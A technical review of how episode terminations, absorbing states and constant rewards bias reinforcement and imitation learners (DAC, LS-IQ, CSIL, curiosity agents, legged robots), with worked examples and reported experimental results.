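HalfCheetah episodes all last 1000 steps, so an episode's length doesn't indicate its quality. Agents trained with wrong rewards there mostly did no better than cloning. On the mixture of medium and expert recordings, ATAC with the reversed reward scored 41.0, close to the 40.7 of the medium policy alone. Both the medium and expert styles of running keep the agent within the data, and the reversed reward evidently led it to choose the slower one.

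The medium-replay data for Hopper have a similar weakness. They include many ways to stay upright, so the need to survive rules out fewer behaviors and the reward matters more. With the reversed reward, PSPI stayed up for all 1000 steps in every run, but its normalized score was only 31.0, a return of about 990. It had probably learned to stand still, the worst way to survive. With the true reward, it scored 101.4. Researchers usually consider varied data an advantage, but it can make an offline learner more dependent on a correct reward.

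IQL and CQL were less reliable than ATAC and PSPI, and CQL failed on nearly all the Walker2d datasets when the rewards were wrong. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.0 with zero rewards, and 2.1 in a control that kept the true reward but deleted the falls. The missing terminations, rather than the wrong rewards, may therefore have caused the failure. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become less stable without terminations.

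The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the medium Hopper data whatever the reward. Pessimism cannot explain this robustness, because the method does not use it. Li and colleagues suggest that the method depends less on rewards because it does not explicitly maximise return.

They also tested whether staying within the data keeps an agent safe. They removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated navigation tasks, then trained ATAC and PSPI as usual. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16, but exceeded it several times over on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Removing the unsafe steps helped but did not guarantee a safe policy.

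For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues chose up to two settings that control the degree of pessimism, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward in D4RL and Meta-World. For D4RL, they based the choice on the true score. The final runs used new seeds, but a user without access to the true reward could not have chosen the settings this way, so the results show that good settings exist but not that such a user could find them.

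Later work mostly treats the effect as real and works around it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which learns from human preferences, does most of its testing outside D4RL to avoid the survival instinct. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL with all rewards set to zero to get a reference score for each task. On most tasks, zero rewards gave the lower bound and the true reward the upper bound, though the lower bound was not necessarily a low score. The paper also warns that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when all the data come from experts, which fits Li and colleagues' account.

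*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) seems to disagree. It learns a reward from ranked recordings, and training with that reward works about as well on D4RL as training with the true one. The paper therefore stresses the importance of a well-designed reward, arguing that an agent needs one for its value estimates to match the returns it will get. Both findings can be true, because an agent trained on zero rewards can behave well even though its value estimates contain no information about the task.

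### Curiosity without an ending

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the agent is rewarded for surprise. A network predicts certain features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the reward is the squared error of that prediction. This error is never negative, so with the usual zero reward after termination, curiosity would have a built-in survival bias.

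But these agents got no end-of-episode signal, so when a game ended, they kept bootstrapping from the first screen of the next one. No state was absorbing, and dying was bad only if the start of the game was less interesting than where the agent already was.

The start of the game was usually less interesting because the agent had seen it many times and could predict it well. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step from surprise, but after dying it spends 100 steps on familiar screens, earning 0.1 per step, before earning 0.5 again. At γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth 50 and dying about 25. With an absorbing state, dying would be worth 0. Restarting therefore weakens the preference for survival and can reverse it. An agent stuck in a corner that it predicts perfectly would do better to die and start again.

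In Breakout, a curious agent learned to keep the ball in play without seeing the score or the end of the game. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing the last life restores the uniform wall. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped working properly. Across 48 Atari games, curious agents scored more than a random player in 70% or 75% of them, depending on the features they predicted, but did worse than random in some.

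The survival preference plausibly arises because the algorithm rewards novelty and dying returns the agent to a familiar starting screen. Scores alone do not test this explanation. In Breakout, the agent might instead pursue complicated brick patterns for their own sake and survive as a by-product. Starting each new game on an unfamiliar screen would distinguish the two explanations, because dying would then lead somewhere new.

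The curiosity reward also changes as the agent learns. If the game is deterministic and the predictor becomes perfect, the reward falls to zero everywhere and all policies again earn the same total. If part of the world is random, the predictor keeps making errors there, so the agent can keep earning reward from it. When researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel, the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal, even though reaching it earned a separate reward.

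## How can the bias be removed from an imitation learner?

A constant reward of c per step favours long episodes if c > a and short ones if c < a, where a is the reward per step in the absorbing state. Most imitation learners learn c from data and leave a at zero. A designer can remove the bias by having the learner learn a as well, or by choosing a reward formula that averages zero once the agent imitates well. A third option is to change how the learner treats the end of an episode, so that the agent neither gains nor loses by reaching it.

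### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues take the first route in Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). Their algorithm edits the recorded steps and otherwise trains much as before.

1. When an episode terminates, the program rewrites its last step so that it leads to an absorbing state.
2. It adds one more step, from the absorbing state to itself.
3. It gives every state an extra number, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. All the other numbers in the absorbing state are 0. Hopper's 11 numbers become 12.
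4. It makes these changes to both the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes, so the discriminator learns to score the absorbing state like any other state.
5. The value function trains on the added steps with the discriminator's latest rewards, and the target no longer drops to r at the end of an episode.

On the added step, bootstrapping brings the value of the absorbing state, s_a, to r(s_a)/(1 − γ). It then carries that value back to earlier steps. The return from the last real step becomes

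R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

An untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives the absorbing state the same reward as every other state, so c = a and the agent has no reason to prolong or shorten an episode. The same is true once the agent matches the demonstrator, because the best discriminator then also outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Before that point, the absorbing reward depends on how often the demonstrator's and the agent's episodes end. Suppose the demonstrator's episodes all terminate after 10 steps and the agent's after 20. The added step makes up 1/11 of the demonstrator's data and 1/21 of the agent's, so the best discriminator assigns it D = 21/32, or 0.66. If the agent's episodes last only 5 steps, D falls to 0.35. Ending an episode therefore earns a higher reward when the agent's episodes are too long and a lower one when they are too short.

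In Hopper, a good demonstrator never falls, so the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data and D is close to zero there. The reward ln D normally teaches the agent to fall on purpose. But at D = 0.01, the absorbing state gives a reward of −4.6 per step, or −460 in total at γ = 0.99. Falling after ten steps then returns about −420, while matching the demonstrator forever returns −69. With a = 0, falling would have returned about −7, much more than matching the demonstrator.

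The remedy also fixes the three-state example, in which an agent gets more reward by stepping back before it finishes. With the added steps, the demonstrator's data has three equally common steps, and the data of an agent that loops once has five.

| Step | Share of demonstrator's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | D | −ln(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → s2 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| s2 → s1 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
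| s2 → end | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Absorbing state to itself | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

At γ = 0.99, the direct path is now worth 97.7, the path with one loop 96.4, and looping forever about 30. The reward is still never negative, but the agent no longer loses reward by finishing.

The program has to distinguish episodes that terminated from those that ran out of time, because a timeout should not lead to the absorbing state. It also has to preserve the proportion of absorbing steps when it subsamples the demonstrations. If a programmer keeps every twentieth step of a 100-step demonstration and also keeps the added absorbing step, that step makes up 1/6 of the demonstrator's data, compared with 1/101 of the data from the agent's full 100-step episodes. The discriminator would then output 0.94 for the absorbing state even if the agent imitated perfectly, and the agent would have an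 incentive to finish early.

### Why not insert the value directly?

Kostrikov and colleagues tried using the formula for R_T to calculate the absorbing state's value from the current reward, but found this much less stable than training the value function to estimate it.

They don't explain why, but the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, is a likely cause. If the discriminator's output for the absorbing state drifts from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward −ln(1−D) rises by 0.22 and the return from the last real step jumps by 22. A bootstrapped estimate moves only part of the way at each update, so it averages over many versions of the discriminator.

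### Evidence from robot arms and a large ablation

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two tasks where the goal is to finish quickly. In both, a simulated Kuka robot arm faces three blocks on a table. In one task it has to reach a named block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it has to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand controller while wearing a virtual-reality headset.

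In the Kuka runs, the agent with the reward −ln(1−D) and no learned absorbing reward failed completely. DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators, although their recordings were noisy and not always efficient. However, DAC's published algorithm uses the reward h = ln D − ln(1−D), which can be positive or negative. If the Kuka runs also used it, the two agents differed in both the reward formula and the treatment of episode endings, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

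A further experiment isolates the effect of the learned absorbing reward by switching it on or off while keeping the two-signed reward and the reinforcement learning algorithm fixed. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that learning the absorbing reward is necessary even with a two-signed reward.

Orsini and colleagues ran the broadest test, training more than 250,000 agents on ten tasks. They chose each agent's settings at random, including the reward formula and whether to use the absorbing state. For each choice, they report the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

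In five of the tasks, longer episodes go with better behaviour. Four involve walking or hopping robots, and the fifth involves a robot hand that must not drop a pen. Without the absorbing state, −ln(1−D) did much better on these tasks than the other formulas, but adding the state removed that advantage. With the absorbing state, h was the best formula on all tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, and ln D was only marginally worse.

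This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two hand-tuned agents, because the pattern appeared even though dozens of other settings varied. But it mostly concerns one direction of the bias. None of the five tasks rewards finishing early, so the ablation shows that the remedy works with rewards that would otherwise make agents fall. It provides little evidence about whether the remedy stops agents from prolonging a task, for which the Kuka tasks are better evidence.

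The choice of reward formula still matters after the bias is removed. With the absorbing state on, −ln(1−D) lagged on Humanoid and the pen task but did best on two tasks with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this formula suits human demonstrations because it caps the penalty for failing to match them exactly. An exact match may be impossible in those two tasks, since the demonstrators could stop when they liked but the agent always had to continue for 200 steps.

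### Methods that never write down a reward

Some imitation learners have no discriminator whose output could serve as the absorbing reward. IQ-Learn, for example, learns Q-values directly from the demonstrations. The reward is only implied, as the difference between the value of a step and the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common version of this method in effect pushes the implied reward towards one fixed number on the demonstrator's steps and another on the agent's. With standard settings these are r_max = 1 and r_min = −1, so the method resembles SQIL with labels of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

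IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero after an episode ends. An agent that crashes then gets a target of −1 for its last step, while one that carries on badly forever gets −100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent does better by crashing. LS-IQ instead gives the absorbing state the value r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is r_max if the step came from a demonstration and r_min if it came from the agent. The target for the crash is now −1 − 99 = −100, the same as for carrying on badly, so crashing no longer gives the agent an advantage.

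Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this change by itself in a small task. The agent is a point that starts in one of four places and has to reach a green area in the middle. The episode ends if it enters a red area. The demonstrator always takes the shortest path and never touches the red. The agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's treatment of endings, but it solved the task with the new one.

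The LS-IQ results on simulated robots are harder to attribute to reward bias. One version of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and a humanoid called Atlas, where episodes are more likely to end early than in Ant and HalfCheetah. Reward bias could explain this, but the robots differ in other ways too. LS-IQ also makes several other changes, one of which, using fixed Q-value targets for demonstrated steps, improved performance significantly.

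LS-IQ calculates the absorbing value directly, a shortcut that destabilised DAC. It probably doesn't destabilise LS-IQ because r_A is a fixed number there, so the calculated value never jumps. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that, for a given reward, calculating the value and bootstrapping it eventually lead to the same Q-values, so the choice affects only the path that training takes.

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It adapted LS-IQ to a drone that uses a depth camera to fly between obstacles at about seven metres per second. An episode ends when the drone reaches the goal or hits something. Bootstrapping the absorbing value often made training unstable, and calculating it worked much better. The absorbing rewards were also fixed numbers.

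At first, the absorbing state's reward was +2 on demonstrated steps and −2 on the agent's. With these values, agents received high rewards at the end of an episode even when they were dangerously close to obstacles, so Kim and colleagues also lowered the +2 to 0. On a 60-metre test course with one tree per 25 square metres, their drone flew 40 metres on average over 30 trials, compared with 19 metres for a version of LS-IQ with bootstrapping and the original rewards. In a sparser forest, the distances were 64 and 40 metres. The two versions differ in both bootstrapping and rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped more.

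The asymmetric numbers bring back a mild survival bias. If the agent matches the demonstrator and half of the data comes from each, an ordinary step has an average label of 0, but the absorbing state has an average of −1. Ending the flight is then slightly worse than continuing, even at the goal. This bias may suit a fast drone in a forest, because a collision is far worse than a delay, but the designers have again chosen it by hand.

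### One absorbing state for every ending

DAC sends every terminated episode to the same absorbing state, whether the agent succeeded or failed. Jena and colleagues object that this can hide the difference. If much of the return comes from the absorbing state, an agent can collect that return by ending episodes in any way, as long as it does so about as often as the demonstrator.

A version of DAC was compared against the two-signed reward h on the five mazes. In the runs with h, the absorbing state had the usual reward of zero.

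| Task | Endings that count as failure | DAC | h, no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | None | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of three wrong doors | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door before the red one | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | Touching lava | 76% | 97% |

The GoToDoor result closely matches the objection, since an agent that ended the episode at a random door would succeed 25% of the time and DAC succeeded 26% of the time. But the objection fits RedBlueDoors badly. Rushing to end the episode always fails there, yet DAC opened the doors in the right order in 70% of episodes, so its agents could evidently tell a successful ending from a failed one.

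They can do so because the discriminator still scores the last step before the absorbing state. Stepping into lava is unlike anything in the demonstrations, so that step gets a low reward, even though the reward in the absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. Whether this difference is large enough depends on the reward formula.

Suppose an agent imitates perfectly up to its last step and then opens the wrong door. With −ln(1−D), matching steps and the absorbing state each give a reward of 0.69 per step, so the right door has a return of 69.3 at γ = 0.99. The wrong door gives 0 on the last step and leads to the same absorbing state, for a return of 68.6. A neural network's errors could easily hide this 1% difference. With h, matching steps and the absorbing state give 0, so the reward of −4.6 for a wrong step with D = 0.01 is easy to distinguish.

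The objection is stronger early in training, when the agent rarely finishes and so the discriminator associates the absorbing state with the demonstrator. If D is 0.9 there, the reward −ln(1−D) is 2.3 per step, against 0.69 for an ordinary step at D = 0.5. Reaching any door five steps sooner then gains about 8, while a wrong last step loses only 0.69. The agent should therefore head for the nearest door until it finishes often enough for the absorbing state's reward to fall.

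The results are also weaker evidence against DAC than they seem. The original algorithm stores and reuses old experience, while Jena and colleagues based their version on PPO, which learns mostly from fresh experience. Their version reached only 83% in DoorKey, where episodes end early only on success, so the objection cannot apply. They suggest that it learned the absorbing reward slowly or unstably, which may also explain part of the shortfall in RedBlueDoors and DistShift. Each figure comes from three agents, as in their other experiments.

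A designer can also give each ending its own absorbing state. If the goal and the lava had separate indicators, only the goal's absorbing state would appear in the demonstrations, and the discriminator would penalise the lava's for ever. However, the simulator would have to report which ending occurred, and that is close to supplying the true reward. A simpler variant would copy the last observation into the absorbing state instead of filling it with zeros, so that the discriminator's input would include the lava or the open door. Neither Kostrikov and colleagues nor Jena and colleagues tested these variants.

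LS-IQ already distinguishes a crash from reaching the goal to some extent, because it attaches the absorbing value to the step that ended the episode. With labels of ±1, the last step before a crash has a target of −100, because it appears only in the agent's data. The last step before the goal appears in both the expert's and the agent's data, with targets of +100 and −100, so its value settles near zero.

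Jena and colleagues also object that DAC requires changes to the environment, which users may be unable to edit. This is a minor obstacle because the algorithm rewrites episodes after recording them, so it needs only a reliable signal that an episode has terminated.

### The case for two-signed rewards

Jena and colleagues recommend using h alone and leaving the absorbing reward at zero. They support this with the ideal discriminator from their looping argument, which now gives a reward of R for the demonstrator's action and −R for any other.

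Consider an agent that copies the demonstrator up to the last step. If it finishes, it earns R. If it alternates between wrong and right actions for ever instead, it earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

Looping lowers the agent's return for any discount factor. Ending early lowers it too, because an agent that leaves the demonstrated path can receive at most R on each step before its last and −R on the last, which is always worse than finishing properly.

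The argument compares perfect imitation with near-perfect imitation. It leaves out the start of training, when h is negative on average and an agent can get a higher return by ending the episode early. Even with this ideal discriminator, the average stays negative until the agent chooses the demonstrator's action on more than half of its steps.

The incentive to end the episode early does less harm in the mazes. The demonstrations there last only about ten steps, and in Empty and DoorKey the agent can end the episode early only by succeeding. In Hopper it can do so by falling, which needs no skill. This may be why h did so well for Jena and colleagues and so badly in Wang's experiments on walking robots.

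The result also depends on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, another robot that can end its episodes by falling, Wang found that an agent trained with the reward h scored 0.32 with PPO but imitated very well with TD3, which reuses stored experience. The reward ln D failed with both. Stored experience may help because the agent keeps learning from its longer early episodes after it starts falling quickly, although the experiment didn't test this.

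The two remedies work well together because each covers a weakness of the other. When the agent matches the demonstrator, h is zero on every step, so an absorbing reward of zero is correct. Earlier in training, zero is not correct, and the learned absorbing reward penalizes quitting as much as continuing. h, in turn, makes a right last step easier to tell from a wrong one. DAC, as described in its paper, combines the two, and so does the best overall configuration that Orsini and colleagues found.

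### Endings that are not part of the task

Sometimes the agent should not treat the early end of an episode as a termination. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a robot policy that improves by learning from a supervisor's interventions. The episode ends when the supervisor triggers an emergency stop. If the code records this stop as a termination, the agent loses all later reward, and that loss outweighs everything else in its objective.

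A control experiment set the reward learned from interventions to zero but kept the terminations. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, but it abandoned its initial behaviour and its success rate collapsed. The remedy is to record the stop at an intervention as a truncation rather than a termination. Marking the stop as terminal also conflicts with the paper's theory, because it changes the rules of the environment and the proofs assume that those rules stay the same.

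That remedy would be wrong for a real failure, after which the agent can do nothing more. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes what happens when a learner does not account for such a failure in contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses no demonstrations. The agent learns which actions lead to a given goal by comparing the states that followed an action with unrelated states.

The method accounts for which states followed an action but not for how long the agent survived afterward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that fails after 20 steps has lived through only 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of its possible discounted future. If the learner treats that 18% as the whole, a dangerous action can look as good as a safe one. *Arrive and Survive* calls the lost part the missing survival mass and corrects for it both when training the value estimates and when choosing actions, using only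 the signal that a failure occurred. In navigation and walking tasks where failure is common, agents with the corrections survived more often and reached more goals.

A learner with a constant reward of +1 also maximises 1 − γ^T, up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Here a preference for survival corrects an error, because the method had left out the penalty for failing.

### A lander that hovers

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, switched off early endings in Lunar Lander and still saw agents hover over the landing site. Switching them off should remove the bias completely, because a constant added to the reward then changes every return by the same amount.

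The agents learned from ten human demonstrations. In the usual version of the task, crashing, flying out of view and landing all end the episode, and GAIL scored about as well as the human. When none of these events ended the episode, GAIL landed from some starting positions and hovered from others. One of two GAIL variants averaged 170 points and the other −69, compared with 254 for the human. The paper's two tables are inconsistent about which variant got which score.

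The agent must be hovering because a hovering step gives at least as much reward as a step resting on the ground. Wang and colleagues attribute the hovering to survival bias and suggest that non-negative rewards cause it. The sign of the rewards cannot be the full explanation, because subtracting 10 from every reward would make them all negative without changing how the policies rank.

They found that, at the goal, GAIL's discriminator scored resting with the engines off only slightly higher than other actions. Resting could also earn too little reward if the demonstrations and the agent's episodes differ in length. Suppose a recording stops soon after touchdown, so that resting makes up 10% of the demonstrations. An agent that lands and then waits for the time limit might rest for 82% of its episode. The best discriminator then gives D = 0.11 for resting and 0.83 for flying. The reward −ln(1−D)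 is 0.12 for resting and 1.79 for flying, so the agent gains by taking off again. Once it hovers too much, the discriminator starts to score resting higher. This would explain why every adversarial method they tested swung between landing and partly hovering during training.

Their own remedy multiplies the discriminator's reward by a confidence score between 0 and 1. To compute the score, they train one network to copy a random network's outputs on the demonstrated steps. The copy is accurate only near the demonstrations, so its error measures how unfamiliar a step is. Resting at the goal is familiar, so it keeps its reward, but hovering there is unfamiliar enough to lose most of it. When episodes could not end early, the version that multiplies this score by D averaged 257 points.

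An absorbing state can only follow the end of an episode, so Wang and colleagues also built a version of the task in which only a successful landing ends the episode. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes.

| Reward | Usual endings | Only a landing ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| −ln(1−D) | 258 | −7 |
| −ln(1−D), with absorbing state | 271 | 110 |
| D | 251 | 4 |
| D, with absorbing state | 270 | 186 |
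| D × confidence | 263 | 252 |
| D × confidence, with absorbing state | 270 | 258 |

When only a landing ends the episode, a positive reward encourages the agent to stay in the air, and both GAIL variants failed. Adding the absorbing state recovered much of the lost performance, but not all, and scores still varied widely between episodes. Using the confidence score recovered all the lost performance with or without the absorbing state, even though the reward was never negative. Hovering probably earned so little reward under this score that the agent gave up almost nothing by landing.

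One way to test the explanation based on length is to extend every recording to the time limit by repeating its final resting step. The demonstrator and the agent would then rest for similar shares of an episode. If that explanation is right, the agent should stop hovering without any change to the reward formula. If it kept hovering, the more likely cause would be that the discriminator cannot distinguish a lander on the ground from one just above it.

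## When is the bias built in on purpose?

A designer who knows whether ending early is good or bad can choose the sign of the constant reward to match. MountainCar gives a penalty at each step because its episodes end early when the car reaches the goal, and Hopper gives a bonus at each step because its episodes end early when the robot falls. Such step penalties and survival bonuses are common in robotics, but they have side effects because the agent responds to the ending condition as coded, even where it differs from what the designer intended.

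### Making a learned reward negative

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (CSIL) uses a reward that compares a cloned policy q with random choice p. This reward was positive on average, which gave agents an incentive not to finish the robomimic tasks. To fix this, CSIL calculates the reward's largest possible value and subtracts it at every step.

The reward α ln(q/p) has a maximum only if q does. For each number in the action, the cloned policy is a bell curve, and a bell curve with standard deviation σ peaks at a density of 1/(σ√(2π)). The peak would be unlimited if σ could shrink to zero, so the method adds a small constant, σ²_min, to the variance. A random choice between −1 and 1 has a density of 1/2. If α is one divided by the number of action dimensions, the bound is

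r_max = −½ ln(πσ²_min/2) + c̃

The term c̃ comes from the function that squashes actions to between −1 and 1. In theory it has no upper limit, because squashing can concentrate probability near the ends of that range, but the code caps it for numerical stability.

After the subtraction, no step has a reward above zero, the reward in the absorbing state. The agent therefore gains by finishing, as it would with −1 per step, but the reward is still higher for good actions than for bad ones. How strongly it also pushes the agent to finish quickly depends on how tight the bound is. The table ignores squashing and assumes that σ_min is 0.01, that the clone's standard deviation is 0.1, and that the largest reward in the demonstrations is 2.08.

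| Behaviour | Original reward | Minus the theoretical bound (4.38) | Minus the largest reward in the demonstrations (2.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clone's average action | 2.08 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Any action in an unfamiliar state | 0 | −4.38 | −2.08 |
| Three standard deviations off in every dimension | −2.42 | −6.80 | −4.50 |

With the theoretical bound, even perfect imitation receives a reward of −2.30 per step. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* uses the tighter bound in the last column and clips any reward that would still be positive. Good imitation then receives a reward close to zero, and the time pressure applies mainly to an agent that has strayed from the demonstrations.

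The tighter bound has a drawback. The paper warns that its method reinforces flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. If the demonstrator paused before inserting a part, pausing there is a likely action under the clone, so the agent receives only a very small penalty for it. The looser bound would penalize every step of the pause by 2.30, but it would also give the agent more reason to leave the demonstrated path for a faster one.

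Either shift also weakens the theory behind CSIL, which derives its reward so that the cloned policy is already optimal for it. Subtracting a constant preserves that optimality only if the agent cannot change the episode's length.

### A step penalty for a large robot model

The same paper applies the shifted reward to pi-0.5, a large model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions. Retraining such a model by trial and error takes a lot of resources, so the researchers froze it and trained a much smaller policy alongside it. The arm carries out the average of the two policies' actions.

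The experiments used six simulated tasks with about 200 demonstrations each, and trained five agents per task and method for 500,000 steps. When the simulator flags success, the agent enters an absorbing state. The CSIL agents received the shifted reward. The competing reinforcement learning methods received −1 per step on every task except Square, which comes from robomimic, while the other five tasks come from MimicGen. The table gives median success rates.

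| Task | pi-0.5 alone | Learned reward (CSIL) | XQC | ResFit | Policy Decorator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 82% | 96% | 96% |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 5% | 100% | 68% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 10% | 94% | 76% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 12% | 98% | 92% |

The largest gain was on Threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14% to 92%. According to the paper's abstract, the method reached at least 90% success on five of the six tasks, but the final success rates in the paper are that high on only four.

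XQC is the closest comparison because it had the same cloned starting policy, pretraining and initial data as the CSIL agents, and its actions were averaged with pi-0.5's in the same way. However, it lacked CSIL's penalty for departing from the clone, so we can't attribute its collapse on five tasks to the −1 reward alone. Running XQC with both the −1 reward per step and that penalty would separate the two causes.

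ResFit and Policy Decorator differ from CSIL in more ways, including the learning algorithm, but they show that a step penalty can be enough. ResFit beat the learned reward on Mug Cleanup, and Policy Decorator reached 78% on Threading. ResFit's results on Threading varied widely, with a median of 0% and an upper quartile of 96%. The paper also measures how far each run fell short of constant success over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 5. On Threading, ResFit's best quartile was 0.50 and the learned reward's median was 1.04, so ResFit learned the task faster when it worked.

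The paper attributes early collapses in performance to poor value estimates at the start of training, which cause the first updates to destroy the cloned behaviour. An agent that receives −1 per step then gets no guidance until it succeeds again. On Coffee, XQC never recovered the success rate of the unmodified pi-0.5.

Nut Assembly was too hard for every method here. Training pi-0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations raised its success rate on that task to 54%, twice the rate with the learned reward.

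### Keeping a walking robot from quitting

Engineers who train legged robots usually penalise large torques, jerky movements and sliding feet so that the learned behaviour is safe on real hardware. Early in training, a clumsy robot incurs many of these penalties and earns little reward. Because its total reward is negative at every step, it learns to throw itself down, which ends the episode. At −3 per step and γ = 0.99, a single penalty for falling would have to exceed 297 to prevent this.

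The code library legged_gym, from ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab, has a simpler safeguard. By default it raises any negative total reward to zero, which a comment in the code says is to avoid early termination problems. It adds the penalty for falling afterwards, so that the clipping does not erase it. The robot can then never gain by falling. The drawback is that totals of −0.1 and −3 both become zero, so a very clumsy robot gets no immediate reward for becoming slightly less clumsy.

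A survival bonus avoids that loss, because it raises every total by the same amount. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train the humanoid robots Atlas and Unitree G1 to walk with a human gait. The robots spend some episodes imitating recorded human motion and others following commands for speed and turning rate. The bonus is 30 at every step, compared with at most 10 for following the commands. Zhang and colleagues say it is meant to discourage early endings and keep the total positive.

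The second purpose matters most in the imitation episodes. For each quantity the robot should match, such as the torso's speed, the reward is proportional to

5 exp(−e/10) − e²

where e is the error, scaled by how much that quantity varies in the recording. This becomes negative once e exceeds about 2. On Atlas, the bonus of 30 keeps the total positive until the errors in all the tracked quantities reach about 3, leaving the smaller penalties aside.

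### When standing still pays

A large survival bonus also makes caution attractive. In *HuMBLE*'s command-following episodes, a robot told to walk straight ahead at one metre per second gets 35.1 if it stands still: 30 for survival, 5 for not turning and 0.1 for its speed. It gets 40 if it obeys perfectly.

If walking carries some risk of a fall, then at γ = 0.99 it is better only if the robot falls less than about once in 700 steps, which is 14 seconds at this controller's 50 steps per second. Without the bonus, the scores would be 5.1 and 10, and walking would be better even with a fall about every two seconds. The bonus means that walking must be much safer before a learner should start moving, though it does not change which of two equally safe gaits is better.

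*HuMBLE*'s robots do walk, probably because they begin the command-following stage with a policy that has already learned to walk from the recordings, and they keep practising imitation alongside it. Standing still greatly reduces the reward in the imitation episodes. If the recording shows a steady walk at one metre per second, a motionless robot can have a speed error of 5, which lowers the speed part of the reward from 5 to about −22.

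In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple policies from scratch on the standard simulated walkers by trying small random changes and keeping what worked. They found that the survival bonus could lead to policies that stood still for the full thousand steps, so they subtracted it from the reward during training.

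In Hopper, subtracting the bonus leaves a reward that is mostly forward speed. Without discounting, an episode's score then depends almost entirely on the distance travelled. A robot that lurches forward and falls outscores one that stands still and earns nothing, so the search favours forward movement. Falling still lowers the score, because the robot loses the distance it would have covered later. The remedy suits a method that compares whole episodes, because each improvement in balance increases the distance travelled.

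### Ending episodes to save training time

Designers also choose where episodes end. *DeepMimic* (2018), by Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements such as backflips, and ended most episodes as soon as the head or torso touched the ground. The imitation reward is never negative, so ending the episode early acts as a penalty for falling, as in Hopper.

Ending the episode early also changes what the agent practises. A character that has fallen during a backflip cannot get back into the recorded motion, so if the episode continued, much of the early training data would show it struggling on the floor. Much of the neural network's training would then be on situations that a competent character never meets.

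Zhang and colleagues also end episodes early for this reason, and not only for falls. An episode ends if the height of Atlas's torso differs from the recording by more than 0.4 metres, if one foot hits the other, or if a contact force exceeds 12,000 newtons. In the command-following episodes, it also ends if the torso drops below half a metre.

With any of these endings, the agent loses all the reward it would have received later. A robot that receives 40 per step loses 3,960 in future reward whether it brushes one foot against the other or falls flat. This is convenient if the designer wants none of these events to happen, but it works poorly if some are much worse than others or if a robot has to brush its feet together occasionally to learn to turn.

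### Constraints as possible endings

A softer version makes a violation only a possible ending. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state and action a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, which falls as the violation gets worse. (This α is unrelated to the scale factor in CSIL.) The value target becomes

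y = αr + γαV(s')

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary target, and setting α = 0 treats the step as the end of the episode and also removes its reward. An earlier method for legged robots, Constraints as Terminations, is a special case. Violating a constraint changes only the target and does not stop the simulator, so the agent can keep learning from what happens next.

Suppose a robot earns 3 per step and has a value of 300. With α = 0.9, one violation lowers this value to 270, and violating the constraint at every step lowers it to about 25. Each violation therefore removes a fraction of the agent's value rather than a fixed amount. An agent that expects to earn little has almost nothing to lose, so the constraint is weakest for the least competent agents.

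The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because negative rewards would create a minimum-time bias. If the robot earned −3 per step, it could raise its value from −300 to about −25 by violating the constraint at every step, since violations shorten the future over which it collects rewards.

Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two accounts of what happens after a possible ending. In the first, the agent enters an absorbing state and makes no more decisions. In the second, which they call virtual termination, it keeps acting but receives no more reward. The expected reward is the same in both, but many algorithms also penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, and that penalty continues after the ending only under virtual termination.

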